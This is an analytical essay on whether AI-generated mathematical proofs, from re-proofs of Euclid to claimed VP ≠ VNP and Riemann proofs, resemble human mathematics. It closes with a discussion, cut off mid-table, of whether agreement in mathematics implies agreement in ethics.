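Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did so once each. For every proposition, a fresh agent received the statement and a list of what it could cite, but not Euclid's proof or any other agent's. It wrote a proof and listed the items it used.

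To measure the overlap between two proofs, the team divided the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites A, B and C, and another cites B, C, D and E, they share two of the five items cited, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. Two proofs that cite exactly the same items have an overlap of 1.

Two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average overlap of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus proof and Euclid's. About 40% of Opus's citations were to starting points (definitions, common notions and postulates), compared with 13% of Euclid's. When the models cited earlier propositions, they tended to go further back in the book than Euclid did. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

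For Proposition 18 of Book 5, the overlap was zero. In modern notation, the proposition is that if $a:b = c:d$, then $(a+b):b = (c+d):d$. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems about ratios, while the model went back to the definition of equal ratios. By that definition, $a:b = c:d$ means that for all positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$, $ma$ is greater than, equal to or less than $nb$ exactly when $mc$ is greater than, equal to or less than $nd$. A direct check can be short. If $n$ is greater than $m$, then

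$$m(a+b) > nb \iff ma > (n-m)b \iff mc > (n-m)d \iff m(c+d) > nd,$$

and the same steps work for "equal to" and "less than". If $n$ is not greater than $m$, then $m(a+b)$ is always greater than $nb$, and $m(c+d)$ is always greater than $nd$.

This argument is at least as easy to follow as Euclid's. It also avoids an assumption that commentators have long criticized, that for any three magnitudes there is a fourth that completes the proportion. Working from first principles can therefore make a proof easier to read, at least when the result is not far from them.

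An AI judge also sorted the proofs into those with exactly Euclid's citations, those that made the same argument in more or less detail, and those that reached the result in a different way. The models departed from Euclid more often on harder propositions. For Opus, the share of proofs that took a different route rose from 10% where Euclid's proof is shortest and leaves little room for alternatives to 69% where it is longest.

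| Model | Same citations | Same route, different detail | Different route | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 4.6% | 66.8% | 26.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% | 0% |

Fable and GPT-6 Astra are newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, and the judge found no errors in their proofs. Fable stayed closer to Euclid's routes than Opus had, but GPT-6 Astra strayed further from them, so greater ability did not consistently make the models more or less like Euclid. Even Fable spelled out far more than Euclid did, using over 4,900 citations in total compared with his 1,889.

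### Style or bookkeeping?

Part of the gap between 40% and 13% may come from differences in how people and models record what they use. Euclid often uses a definition without citing it, and 82 of his 142 starting points never appear in Heath's citations, whereas the models were told to list every item they used. But record-keeping is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the models still cited earlier material when Li and colleagues counted only citations of propositions. When the team told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems, its choices hardly changed.

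The models' different routes were often closer to Euclid's than they looked. When Opus took a different route, on average 47% of the items that only Opus cited were ones that Euclid's own citations depend on. Opus was often using the same underlying material as Euclid but citing more basic parts of it.

The figure of 0.68 is also weaker evidence of a machine style than it seems, because it compares three runs of one model. A person who wrote new proofs for the *Elements* three times would presumably also agree with themselves more than with Euclid. Li and colleagues provide better evidence when they report that different models also generally overlapped more with one another than with Euclid. But the study doesn't compare Euclid with a second human. If two modern geometers also overlapped by only 0.37, the difference between Opus and Euclid would not be evidence of a machine style.

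All three models were almost certainly trained on Euclid, or on textbooks based on him. Memory would make their proofs more like his, so it could explain the similarities but not the differences. Fable may have followed Euclid's route 93% of the time because it remembered the *Elements* better, not because it reasons more like a Greek geometer.

The classification also depends on the AI judge. Two of the human authors checked all 29 errors it reported in the Opus runs and upheld 26. They also checked 18 of the 371 different-route proofs and agreed with the judge on every one, though they considered four borderline. They did not similarly check the sorting for Fable or GPT-6 Astra, so the contrast between those two models is less certain.

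Li and colleagues mention earlier studies in which AI proofs were wordy, dwelt on local details, and favoured procedures and algebra over geometric insight. Their own word counts partly support the finding on wordiness. Heath's proofs average 314 words, Opus's 568 and Fable's 702, but GPT-6 Astra's only 375. A model that rebuilds an argument from definitions needs more steps, so this habit may explain some of these traits. The team suggests that the habit also makes proofs harder to read, because readers must track more items and how they depend on one another, but it did not test this on readers.

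The experiment could not show whether a machine would invent different concepts, because the models could cite only Euclid's. One reaction to a research proof suggests that a machine can. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the paper introduces "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and called it "some alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing data with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors.

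Moshkovitz was reacting to the paper on the evening of its release, and she found it terribly written, so some of the strangeness may lie in the writing. She still recognized the new object as a code with a test attached, like the ones people had used in this area. She also thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. If so, the theorem doesn't require the bizarre code, and it comes from the model's approach to the proof.

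### Provers that start from axioms

Finding out what a machine would do without human mathematics requires a system that starts with little more than axioms, because language models trained on human mathematics can't show this. AlphaTensor trained from scratch, but people gave it a single problem to solve, so it didn't have to decide what was worth proving, as a mathematician does.

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, from the 1970s, was an early program that chose its own questions. It arrived at the concept of a prime number and conjectured that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. It did not prove its conjectures, and it used rules Lenat had written to judge which ideas were interesting. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of the program's success came from its programming language, Lisp, in which short programs often express meaningful mathematics.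 So human choices helped lead it to the primes, even though nobody had told it about prime numbers.

In Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, a system called Minimo both sets problems and proves them. It uses the same kind of neural network as a language model, but the network starts with random settings and never sees a human proof. People supply only the axioms of a subject and a formal language for writing statements. Training repeats a cycle:

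1. The network writes 200 conjectures. A filter allows only symbols that can continue a grammatical statement, so even a random network produces well-formed ones.
2. The network guides a search for a proof of each conjecture.
3. It trains on the proofs it finds, and learns to write conjectures that it can only just prove.

At first, Minimo proves only 10–20% of its conjectures, so it needs a way to learn from failures. When it tries to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, for instance, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 on the way. It then keeps that proof as though 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this trick, the conjectures soon became too easy.

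Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo for five rounds on logic, arithmetic and group theory. They tested the logic and arithmetic versions on theorems that people had chosen: 35 from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*, and ten from the Natural Number Game, which Kevin Buzzard created to introduce people to Lean. Minimo had not seen these theorems in training, but it proved more of them as it trained on problems it had generated. It needed all five rounds to prove that "A if and only if B" implies "B if and only if A", and that $(n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1$ for all whole numbers $n$ and $m$. The second proof requires induction on the right variable, which Minimo had to choose.

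These results show that practice on self-made problems can improve a prover's performance on human ones. Because the team supplied the theorem statements, the results leave open whether Minimo would have chosen the same theorems as worth proving. People had also chosen the axioms, so any prover that improved enough would eventually prove theorems this close to the axioms.

Minimo's own taste in problems was poor. In group theory it began with statements such as $e = e$. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that for every $g$ in the group,

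$$\text{if } e = (g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2 = e\bigl(e\bigl(e\,(g^{-1})^2\bigr)\bigr).$$

Here $e$ is the identity, so multiplying by it leaves any element unchanged, and both sides equal $e$. The proof took Minimo nine steps, but a mathematician would not think the statement worth recording.

Minimo cannot add to its library, so each proof has to start from the axioms, without lemmas or new definitions, and can be exponentially longer than one that uses them. The easiest way to make a harder problem is therefore to write a longer statement. Minimo has to build from the ground up, while the models that reproved Euclid did so even though they had alternatives. Poesia and colleagues think a successor would need a way to judge which results are useful or interesting. Until a system develops one without human examples, experiments like this can show that machines reach some of our theorems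 from our axioms, but not whether they would build the same mathematics.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides better evidence about concepts. AlphaTensor's predecessor AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players use, such as material balance and king safety. They found many, which AlphaZero could not have copied from people. But they could detect only concepts that people had already defined.

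In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared positions along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with positions along a worse line, and searched for a direction that separated the two.

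The researchers then kept a candidate concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and choose better moves in new ones. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that human players did not already know it.

Four leading grandmasters took part in the final experiment. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for such positions, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. This shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught, but four players are too few to show how much.

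The filters also favoured teachable concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates ideas that people were unlikely to find but can understand once they see them from distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Schut's grandmasters learned ideas of the first kind. If AlphaZero also uses distinctions that nobody could learn, Schut's method would have discarded them or failed to teach them. Pierucci and colleagues add that two machines might converge on a distinction that people could not grasp, so agreement between machines doesn't guarantee that people can understand what they agree on.

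Like mathematics, chess has exact rules and long chains of consequences, and experts in both rely on concepts to decide what to try. But a chess concept only needs to help a player win more often, while a step in a proof has to be valid every time. The grandmasters learned from examples without needing a definition in words, but mathematicians usually need a definition before they can build on an idea. Poesia and colleagues also point out that the rules of chess fix the goal, whereas the rules of mathematics don't determine which conjecture to work on. AlphaZero is therefore evidence that people can learn ideas from a machine that never learned from people, within a game whose purpose people had already set.

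### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

A natural experiment in research mathematics occurred on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP and OpenAI released its own less than four hours later. Leslie Valiant had posed the problem in 1979. Both proofs have Lean versions, with about 73,000 lines in Anthropic's and 440,000 in OpenAI's, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

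The theorem states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. The permanent is like the determinant but without its minus signs. For a 2×2 matrix,

$$\det A = a_{11}a_{22} - a_{12}a_{21}, \qquad \operatorname{perm} A = a_{11}a_{22} + a_{12}a_{21}.$$

For larger matrices, the determinant and the permanent both have one term for each way of choosing an entry from every row without using any column twice. A 20×20 matrix has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such terms. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the determinant has shortcuts that avoid listing them all. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent. In arithmetic modulo 2 and similar number systems, signs make no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant and stating the theorem requires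 a different polynomial.

The two proofs give different lower limits on the number of operations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Anthropic:} \quad & 2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}} \\
\text{OpenAI:} \quad & 2^{\,c'(\log n)^{5/4}}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants. With logarithms to base 2, a fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$. Since $(\log n)^{4/3}$ and $(\log n)^{5/4}$ both eventually exceed any fixed multiple of $\log n$, both limits outgrow every power of $n$. Anthropic's is the stronger, but both are far below the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method uses.

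As far as anyone could tell in the first days, the proofs share their broad strategy. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, from "what little I understand so far", both seem to perform a difficult "compression" and then finish with a diagonalization. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reported for China's Science and Technology Daily that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The different exponents fit this picture, since two copies of one argument would normally give the same limit.

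Diagonalization is among the oldest techniques in the subject. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, one writes a new sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. This sequence cannot be on the list. One can similarly prove that a computation is hard by building something that differs from everything a small computation could produce.

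In Anthropic's proof, the diagonalization covers only one of two cases. Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum separates the cases, and an argument about rank settles the other one. Volker Strassen, who found the seven-multiplication scheme for matrices, developed the asymptotic spectrum to study the limits of such schemes. The proof's ingredients therefore build on human mathematics, although the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur told New Scientist, as 张 reports, that the result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

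Neither system used the best-known human plan for separating the permanent from the determinant, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's Geometric Complexity Theory, which draws on algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry. Aaronson notes that both papers take a more direct route. The two systems' approaches were thus more like each other than like this programme, much as the models that re-proved Euclid overlapped more with one another than with him.

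Such agreement means more when the systems are independent. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes how two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and eighteen minutes apart in July 2026. Both teams credited an AI model with the central idea. But members of both had heard the question at the same institute that month, and Scientific American reports that both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The same model is likely to produce similar ideas when given the same question twice.

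Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are more independent than that, because different companies trained them. But both learned from much the same human literature, which includes diagonalization and in which VP ≠ VNP had been a target for decades. They may have agreed because the problem has a natural solution that any good enough reasoner would find, or because both drew the same approach from that literature.

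## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In every main case, people had asked the question, understood the statement of the result and could check the answer, so three of the five senses of "recognizable" don't separate the cases. The table compares the cases on the other two, which concern ideas and concepts. It also shows how much human mathematics each system learned from and how far digestion had gone by early December 2026. Digestion means extracting a proof's ideas and rewriting them so that others can use them.

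| Result | Size as released | Existing concepts used | Can people follow the ideas? | Human material in training | Digestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | almost 200 terabytes | whole numbers, squares | no | none (people designed the search) | none |
| AlphaTensor, 4×4 modulo 2 | 47 products | sums and products | no | none | no explanation of 47 |
| FunSearch, 512-point cap set | short program | grids, patterns of zeros | partly | code and text | structure described, size unexplained |
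| AlphaEvolve, hypercubes | about 50 lines | orderings, binary digits | yes | code and text | general proof |
| AlphaProof, Olympiad problem 6 | long series of cases | functions, equations | only case by case | some | comments on the code |
| Primitive sets | short paper | von Mangoldt function | yes | extensive | clearer proof and new theorems in a month |
| Unit distance | paper | number fields | yes | extensive | a few pages, published at once |
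| Jacobian conjecture | three polynomials | factoring polynomials | yes, except one choice | extensive | explained in two days |
| Navier–Stokes | 166 pages, 616,000 lines of Lean | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method | the strategy | extensive | early |
| Quasi-Riemann | paper and Lean | Gauss sums, theta functions | yes, for specialists | extensive | improved in days, simplified in weeks |
| Riemann | 17 million lines of Lean | automorphic forms, Galois representations | the strategy and the final step | extensive | 76,000 lines of Lean, 700 written pages |
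| VP ≠ VNP | 73,000 and 440,000 lines of Lean | diagonalization | the broad strategy | extensive | just begun |

### What gets in the way of understanding

A proof's length when it is released is a poor guide to whether people will understand it. AlphaTensor's 47 products fit on a page, but nobody can say why 47 is enough. In an example Gamburd takes from the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, a program by William McCune proved in thirty lines that a single axiom can define a group, but a reader cannot follow any two consecutive lines of the proof. Yet specialists do understand some very long proofs written by people. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) says the proof that black holes are stable, to which he contributed, is well over two thousand pages long.

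Some of the Riemann proof's length was deliberate. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would have run to about 60,000 pages, not 250,000. Alpöge admitted that he let the proof grow because he finds a big number "extremely hilarious".

Strange concepts have not been the obstacle either, mainly because there have been so few. Every result in the table uses concepts that people already had. The closest to an exception is the "bizarre" code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which still belongs to a familiar type. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how people would cope with a truly new concept.

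The digested results are the ones for which somebody has found a short reason. The Jacobian counterexample was three opaque formulas until Tao and others connected it with factoring a polynomial. In ten years, nobody has found a short reason for the Pythagorean triples result, and there may not be one. Mathematicians have no general way to tell in advance whether a short reason exists.

### First proofs and right proofs

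At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao argued that many machine proofs are unfinished work. The written version of his lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), divides problem solving into five stages:

1. Someone, or some program, generates a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
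5. The result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Like Bessis, Tao thinks mathematicians could once aim at the first stage and expect the others to follow. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the rest, so proofs pile up after the second stage. Tao considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if a computer has verified it. He suggests publishing a result only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

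Klainerman gives a good example of the difference between a first proof and the right one. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then showed how the symmetries of an equation's solutions determine whether such a formula exists. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. Both men worked by hand, so this difference isn't unique to proofs made by machines.

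Events in the days after the Riemann announcement fit Tao's account. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several explanations that appeared by the end of November, including a 73-page one that identifies the steps taken on trust. AI systems drafted much of them, although Tao had called their record on exposition "decidedly mixed". But these explanations belong to the third stage, and nobody has yet found the right proof.

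### Whether a certificate is a solution

De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao. On their definition, an argument that people cannot understand is not a proof, so Alpöge's 17 million lines did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, agreed that understanding was missing: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

While mathematicians are still trying to understand a proof, it makes little practical difference whether we call it incomplete, as Tao does, or not a proof at all. The choice matters more if they fail to understand it. By De Toffoli and Duede's definition, nobody has proved that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours contains a Pythagorean triple of a single colour. Yet nobody who accepts the computer check would look for a counterexample. It seems clearer to say that we know the result is true but can't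 explain why.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The letter appeared on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement and ten weeks before the Riemann proof. The signatories, who include Scholze and Viazovska, accept that AI can solve major problems. They object that a solution is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". The letter supports De Toffoli and Duede's view of the purpose of mathematics, but not their claim that the problems remain unsolved.

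Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters in practice because people who need mathematics often don't know what to ask until they understand the subject. A machine that only supplied answers would leave them stuck.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more optimistic. He imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AIs, to which visiting mathematicians could add nothing new. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt thinks the mathematicians would be delighted and get straight to work, because their job is already to understand things.

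One of Timothy Gowers's childhood memories supports Litt's point that one can learn from a problem somebody else has solved. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He started with cubes, not knowing that Euler had settled that case two centuries earlier. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that for $n$th powers, taking differences repeatedly always ends in $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \cdots \times 1$. He failed to prove the theorem but says he learned a lot.

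But Litt's library would be harder to enjoy than this suggests. Most of its books would prove statements as pointless as Minimo's, and some would be too long to finish, so readers would need a guide to what was worth reading.

### Proofs and concepts that may stay out of reach

In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) expect that some machine proofs may never become understandable because of their scale and opacity, not because they involve unfamiliar objects. Long human proofs usually have a hierarchy of lemmas that a reader can summarize, but Yu and Jia think machine proofs often have little structure to extract.

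Yu and Jia propose a requirement for keeping mathematics accessible. Each reader $a$ has a limit $\beta(a)$ on effort and a limit $\delta(a)$ on how much meaning a summary may lose. Every proof $P$ should have a version that takes the reader at most $\beta(a)$ effort, loses at most $\delta(a)$ of the meaning of $P$, and passes the reader's check. There is no agreed measure of lost meaning, so nobody can yet test whether a proof meets the requirement. They accept that some proofs may fail it, which would split mathematics into a part that people can understand and a part that they cannot.

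The Riemann proof counts against their expectation, since more than 99.5% of its lines were removed within five days. The Pythagorean triples proof fits the expectation better, as does a 2-petabyte proof, ten times as large, about colouring whole numbers so that no two numbers and their sum share a colour. Logicians have also shown that the proofs of some true statements can't be made much shorter within a given system, but this doesn't establish whether the theorems mathematicians care about are among them.

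Pierucci and colleagues describe distinctions for which humans have no concept, and these would be a deeper obstacle. Part of their argument is that an idealized model has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so most of those properties have no description at all. But a real model is a finite program, so anything it computes has a finite description, though that description may be as long as the program. Whether models use distinctions that people cannot grasp is, as Pierucci and colleagues say, a question for experiments.

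Their concern is also with what happens inside a model, not with the proofs it writes. Any new concept in a Lean proof must be defined in terms of earlier ones, so people could always unfold the definition, though they might fail to see its point. A model could also use an inexpressible hunch to find an ordinary proof. For example, nobody knows why GPT tried the von Mangoldt function on primitive sets, but specialists understand the proof. Human discoveries can be similar. Klainerman cites Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking.

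### Gowers's test

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers observed that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved were settled by counterexamples. The term "counterexample" is imprecise. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, he found a number $N$ beyond which there are no exceptions, which is a counterexample to the claim that there are exceptions beyond every number. Nobody would describe his theorem that way, because the hard part was finding the primes rather than $N$.

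Gowers suspected that the models succeeded by knowing a lot and trying many paths that people would have dismissed. Gamburd reports that Gowers would be more impressed by proofs whose methods are "new and surprising" but in hindsight "come to seem beautiful and natural". According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, his benchmark is the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, which produced Ellenberg and Gijswijt's upper limit of 2.756.

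The primitive set proof comes closest to meeting the test. It surprised specialists, Lichtman thought it worthy of "The Book", and the random walk now looks like a natural way into the subject. But Gowers, writing four months after the proof appeared, still treated the test as unmet. With the later quasi-Riemann, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs, AI's famous successes are no longer mostly counterexamples. Experts described the quasi-Riemann proof as a synthesis of known ideas, however, and the other two were too new for anyone to say whether they would come to seem natural. The test can only be applied once mathematicians have digested a proof, so a recent proof cannot pass it, however good it is.

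### The AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a test of independence instead, which Gamburd describes. It takes its name from the program that learned chess without human games. One gives a prover "no access to any outside data or theory" and asks it whether Ramanujan's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns the coefficients $\tau(n)$ in

$$x\prod_{n \ge 1}(1 - x^n)^{24} = x - 24x^2 + 252x^3 - \cdots = \sum_{n \ge 1} \tau(n)\,x^n.$$

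In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that $|\tau(p)| \le 2p^{11/2}$ for every prime $p$. For $p = 2$ the bound is about 90 and $|\tau(2)|$ is 24. For $p = 3$ the bound is about 842 and $|\tau(3)|$ is 252. Checking small cases takes only multiplication, but Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on decades of new algebraic geometry. Sarnak predicts that a prover starting from nothing would fail to prove this and most other theorems whose proofs depend on a body of theory. If he is wrong, he says, we would know that important statements are true without understanding why.

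No system has passed Sarnak's test. Language models are not eligible, because their training data includes the theory. AlphaTensor worked only on a problem that people had set up for it. Minimo comes closest to Sarnak's conditions, but it reached only textbook exercises and has no means of building a theory.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because no human could pass either. Deligne had teachers, colleagues and a library. It would be fairer to compare the machine with the whole mathematical community over several centuries. A pass would be more informative, especially if the machine's theory resembled ours.

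### What likeness to human mathematics shows

Several factors made these systems likely to produce familiar mathematics, whether or not independent reasoners would. One was their training data. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, points out that today's models have seen the entire literature and never tire, which explains why their solutions tend to combine available techniques. Tao adds that people spent centuries digesting the mathematics in the textbooks and theories the models train on. The models therefore learned from mathematics that people had already made easy for one another to understand. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, even argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a model's good ideas.

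Published papers rarely record dead ends, so models are trained on much more evidence of how people present proofs than of how they find them. Training could therefore make a model's results look human even if its search does not.

People also choose the problems and decide which solutions deserve attention. Tao notes that companies announce successes more readily than failures, and that the Erdős problems website has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Strange or tedious proofs are more likely to stay unchecked, so the well-known cases probably make machine mathematics look more readable than it is. This bias is weaker for Navier–Stokes and Riemann, because solutions to those problems would have attracted attention in any form, and they are among the least digested results in the table.

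First Proof, a test made of unpublished research problems, removes some of these biases because the systems could not have read the answers and its results include failures. In its second round, four AI systems tried the same ten problems, and expert referees judged both correctness and writing. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution. But mathematicians had chosen the problems and already solved them, so each was known to have a human proof.

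One can express what a resemblance is worth as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{likeness, if independent reasoners converge})}{P(\text{likeness, if they do not})}.$$

How strongly a resemblance to human mathematics supports convergence depends on how many times more likely the resemblance is if convergence is true than if it is false. For a language model, the resemblance is likely either way, because the model was trained on human work. If the two probabilities were 95% and 90%, for instance, someone who had thought convergence as likely as not would raise their estimate from 50% to only about 51%.

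AlphaTensor's rediscovery of Strassen's scheme also has a ratio close to 1, because there was no other scheme to find. Similarity to human work would be much better evidence if a system trained from scratch had many good options and still arrived at ours. AlphaZero's human-like chess concepts come closest to this, though only within one game.

The likeness of recent proofs to human mathematics does support a different conclusion, that human concepts could reach further than people had taken them. Established theories were enough for both the quasi-Riemann proof and the full one. The conclusion holds regardless of where the machines learned those concepts.

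It also gives some reason to expect that the next systems will produce familiar mathematics, as long as they learn from human texts and work on human problems. That could change if training relies more on proof checkers, which reward a correct proof whether or not anyone can read it. AlphaProof, which learned mostly from its own proofs, already wrote Lean code that puzzled the experts, even when they knew the ideas.

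## Whether agreement in mathematics is evidence for agreement in ethics

People who expect a superhuman reasoner to share our ethics often argue by comparison with mathematics. Written out, this convergence argument has five steps:

1. Sufficiently good reasoners reach the same mathematics.
2. Reasoners come to know moral truths in much the same way as mathematical truths.
3. So sufficiently good reasoners reach the same moral truths.
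4. Those truths are ones that humans would recognize.
5. Reasoners who know those truths act on them.

The third step is meant to follow from the first two. The last two are separate claims, and the conclusion would not be very reassuring without them, because a superhuman reasoner might know moral truths that seem alien to us, or know familiar ones and ignore them.

### Philosophers who defend the steps

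G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that someone who starts from 5 + 7 = 25 will naturally conclude that 5 + 7 + 9 = 34. He thought moral disagreements came from similar mistakes, which are harder to correct only because ethics is more intricate. Justin Clarke-Doane quotes this passage in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), alongside Hilary Putnam's claim that the arguments against realism in ethics and in mathematics are "virtually identical".

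Putnam's claim belongs to a family of "companions in guilt" arguments, which support step 2. Their proponents argue that a reason for doubting moral knowledge applies equally to something we are unwilling to give up. For example, if we should doubt moral facts because nobody can see or touch them, we should doubt numbers too. Cowie surveys these arguments and examines three main companions: mathematics, judgements about what to believe, and judgements about one's own interests.

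Derek Parfit defended step 3 in *On What Matters* (2011), claiming that people would come to have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles. The first theory is that we should follow principles that everyone could rationally will, the second that we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the third that we should follow rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. If he was right that they agree, good reasoners would arrive at an ethics made of theories people already hold, which would also support step 4.

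De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, also defend step 3, but they reach a different theory. They argue that reason supports impartial concern for everyone's good. Our ancestors evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive, but it also lets us discover truths that have no survival value, in ethics as in advanced mathematics. Their book *The point of view of the universe* (2014) defends utilitarianism. According to a review of the book, they favour the version that judges each act by its own consequences, which Parfit's convergence does not include. The two theories can disagree about whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Judging each act by its own consequences can require the killing, while the rules that would work best if everyone accepted them probably forbid it.

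Philosophers who expect reason to lead to agreement still disagree with one another. This doesn't refute Parfit, whose claim was about people reasoning under ideal conditions. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, though, he found it deeply unsettling that philosophers such as Bernard Williams and Sharon Street rejected his views, and he used that volume to look for underlying agreement.

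### What a proof settles

The machine results give step 1 only modest support, because most of the systems learned from human mathematics and some problems had only one solution to find. It is also unclear what mathematicians and machines agree about when they accept the same theorem. Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, distinguishes three possibilities for Euclid's theorem about primes:

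- There are infinitely many primes.
- It follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that there are infinitely many primes.
- It follows from those axioms in classical logic that there are infinitely many primes.

Clarke-Doane thinks the third is the most promising description of what mathematicians agree about. The first would commit them to believing that infinitely many objects exist, and the second to a view about which logic is correct.

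A formal proof establishes a claim of the third kind. For instance, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. This axiom says that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of nonempty sets. Some mathematicians reject it, but they can still agree about what follows from it. No machine in the main cases had to decide which axioms to accept. People supplied Minimo's axioms and Euclid's postulates, and they built the system in which AlphaProof and Claude wrote their proofs.

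For some theorems, agreement about what follows from the axioms is nearly as good as agreement about what is true. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would consist of four whole numbers that anyone could check by arithmetic. If one existed, the axioms would imply both that it was a counterexample and that there was none, so they would be inconsistent. As long as the axioms are consistent, the theorem is simply true. The axiom of choice can't be tested in this way, and whether moral claims have a comparable test is a separate question.

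### The same deduction from two moral axioms

Suppose a surgeon can save five dying patients only by killing a sixth and using the organs. The sixth patient has not consented. Nobody else will be affected, and all six lives are equally good. The following Lean theorem can be used to argue for either choice:

```
theorem verdict {Act : Type} (Permissible P : Act → Prop) (a : Act)
    (ax : ∀ x, Permissible x → P x) (fact : ¬ P a) :
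    ¬ Permissible a :=
  fun h => fact (ax a h)
```

Here `ax` is the moral axiom that every permissible act has some property `P`, and `fact` is the assumption that a particular act `a` lacks `P`. The theorem concludes that `a` is not permissible. The proof, on the last line, is that if `a` were permissible, it would have `P` by `ax`, which contradicts `fact`.

A utilitarian and a defender of rights can use the same theorem by filling in different content:

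| | Utilitarian | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom: an act is permissible only if | no available alternative would do more good overall | it does not kill anyone without their consent |
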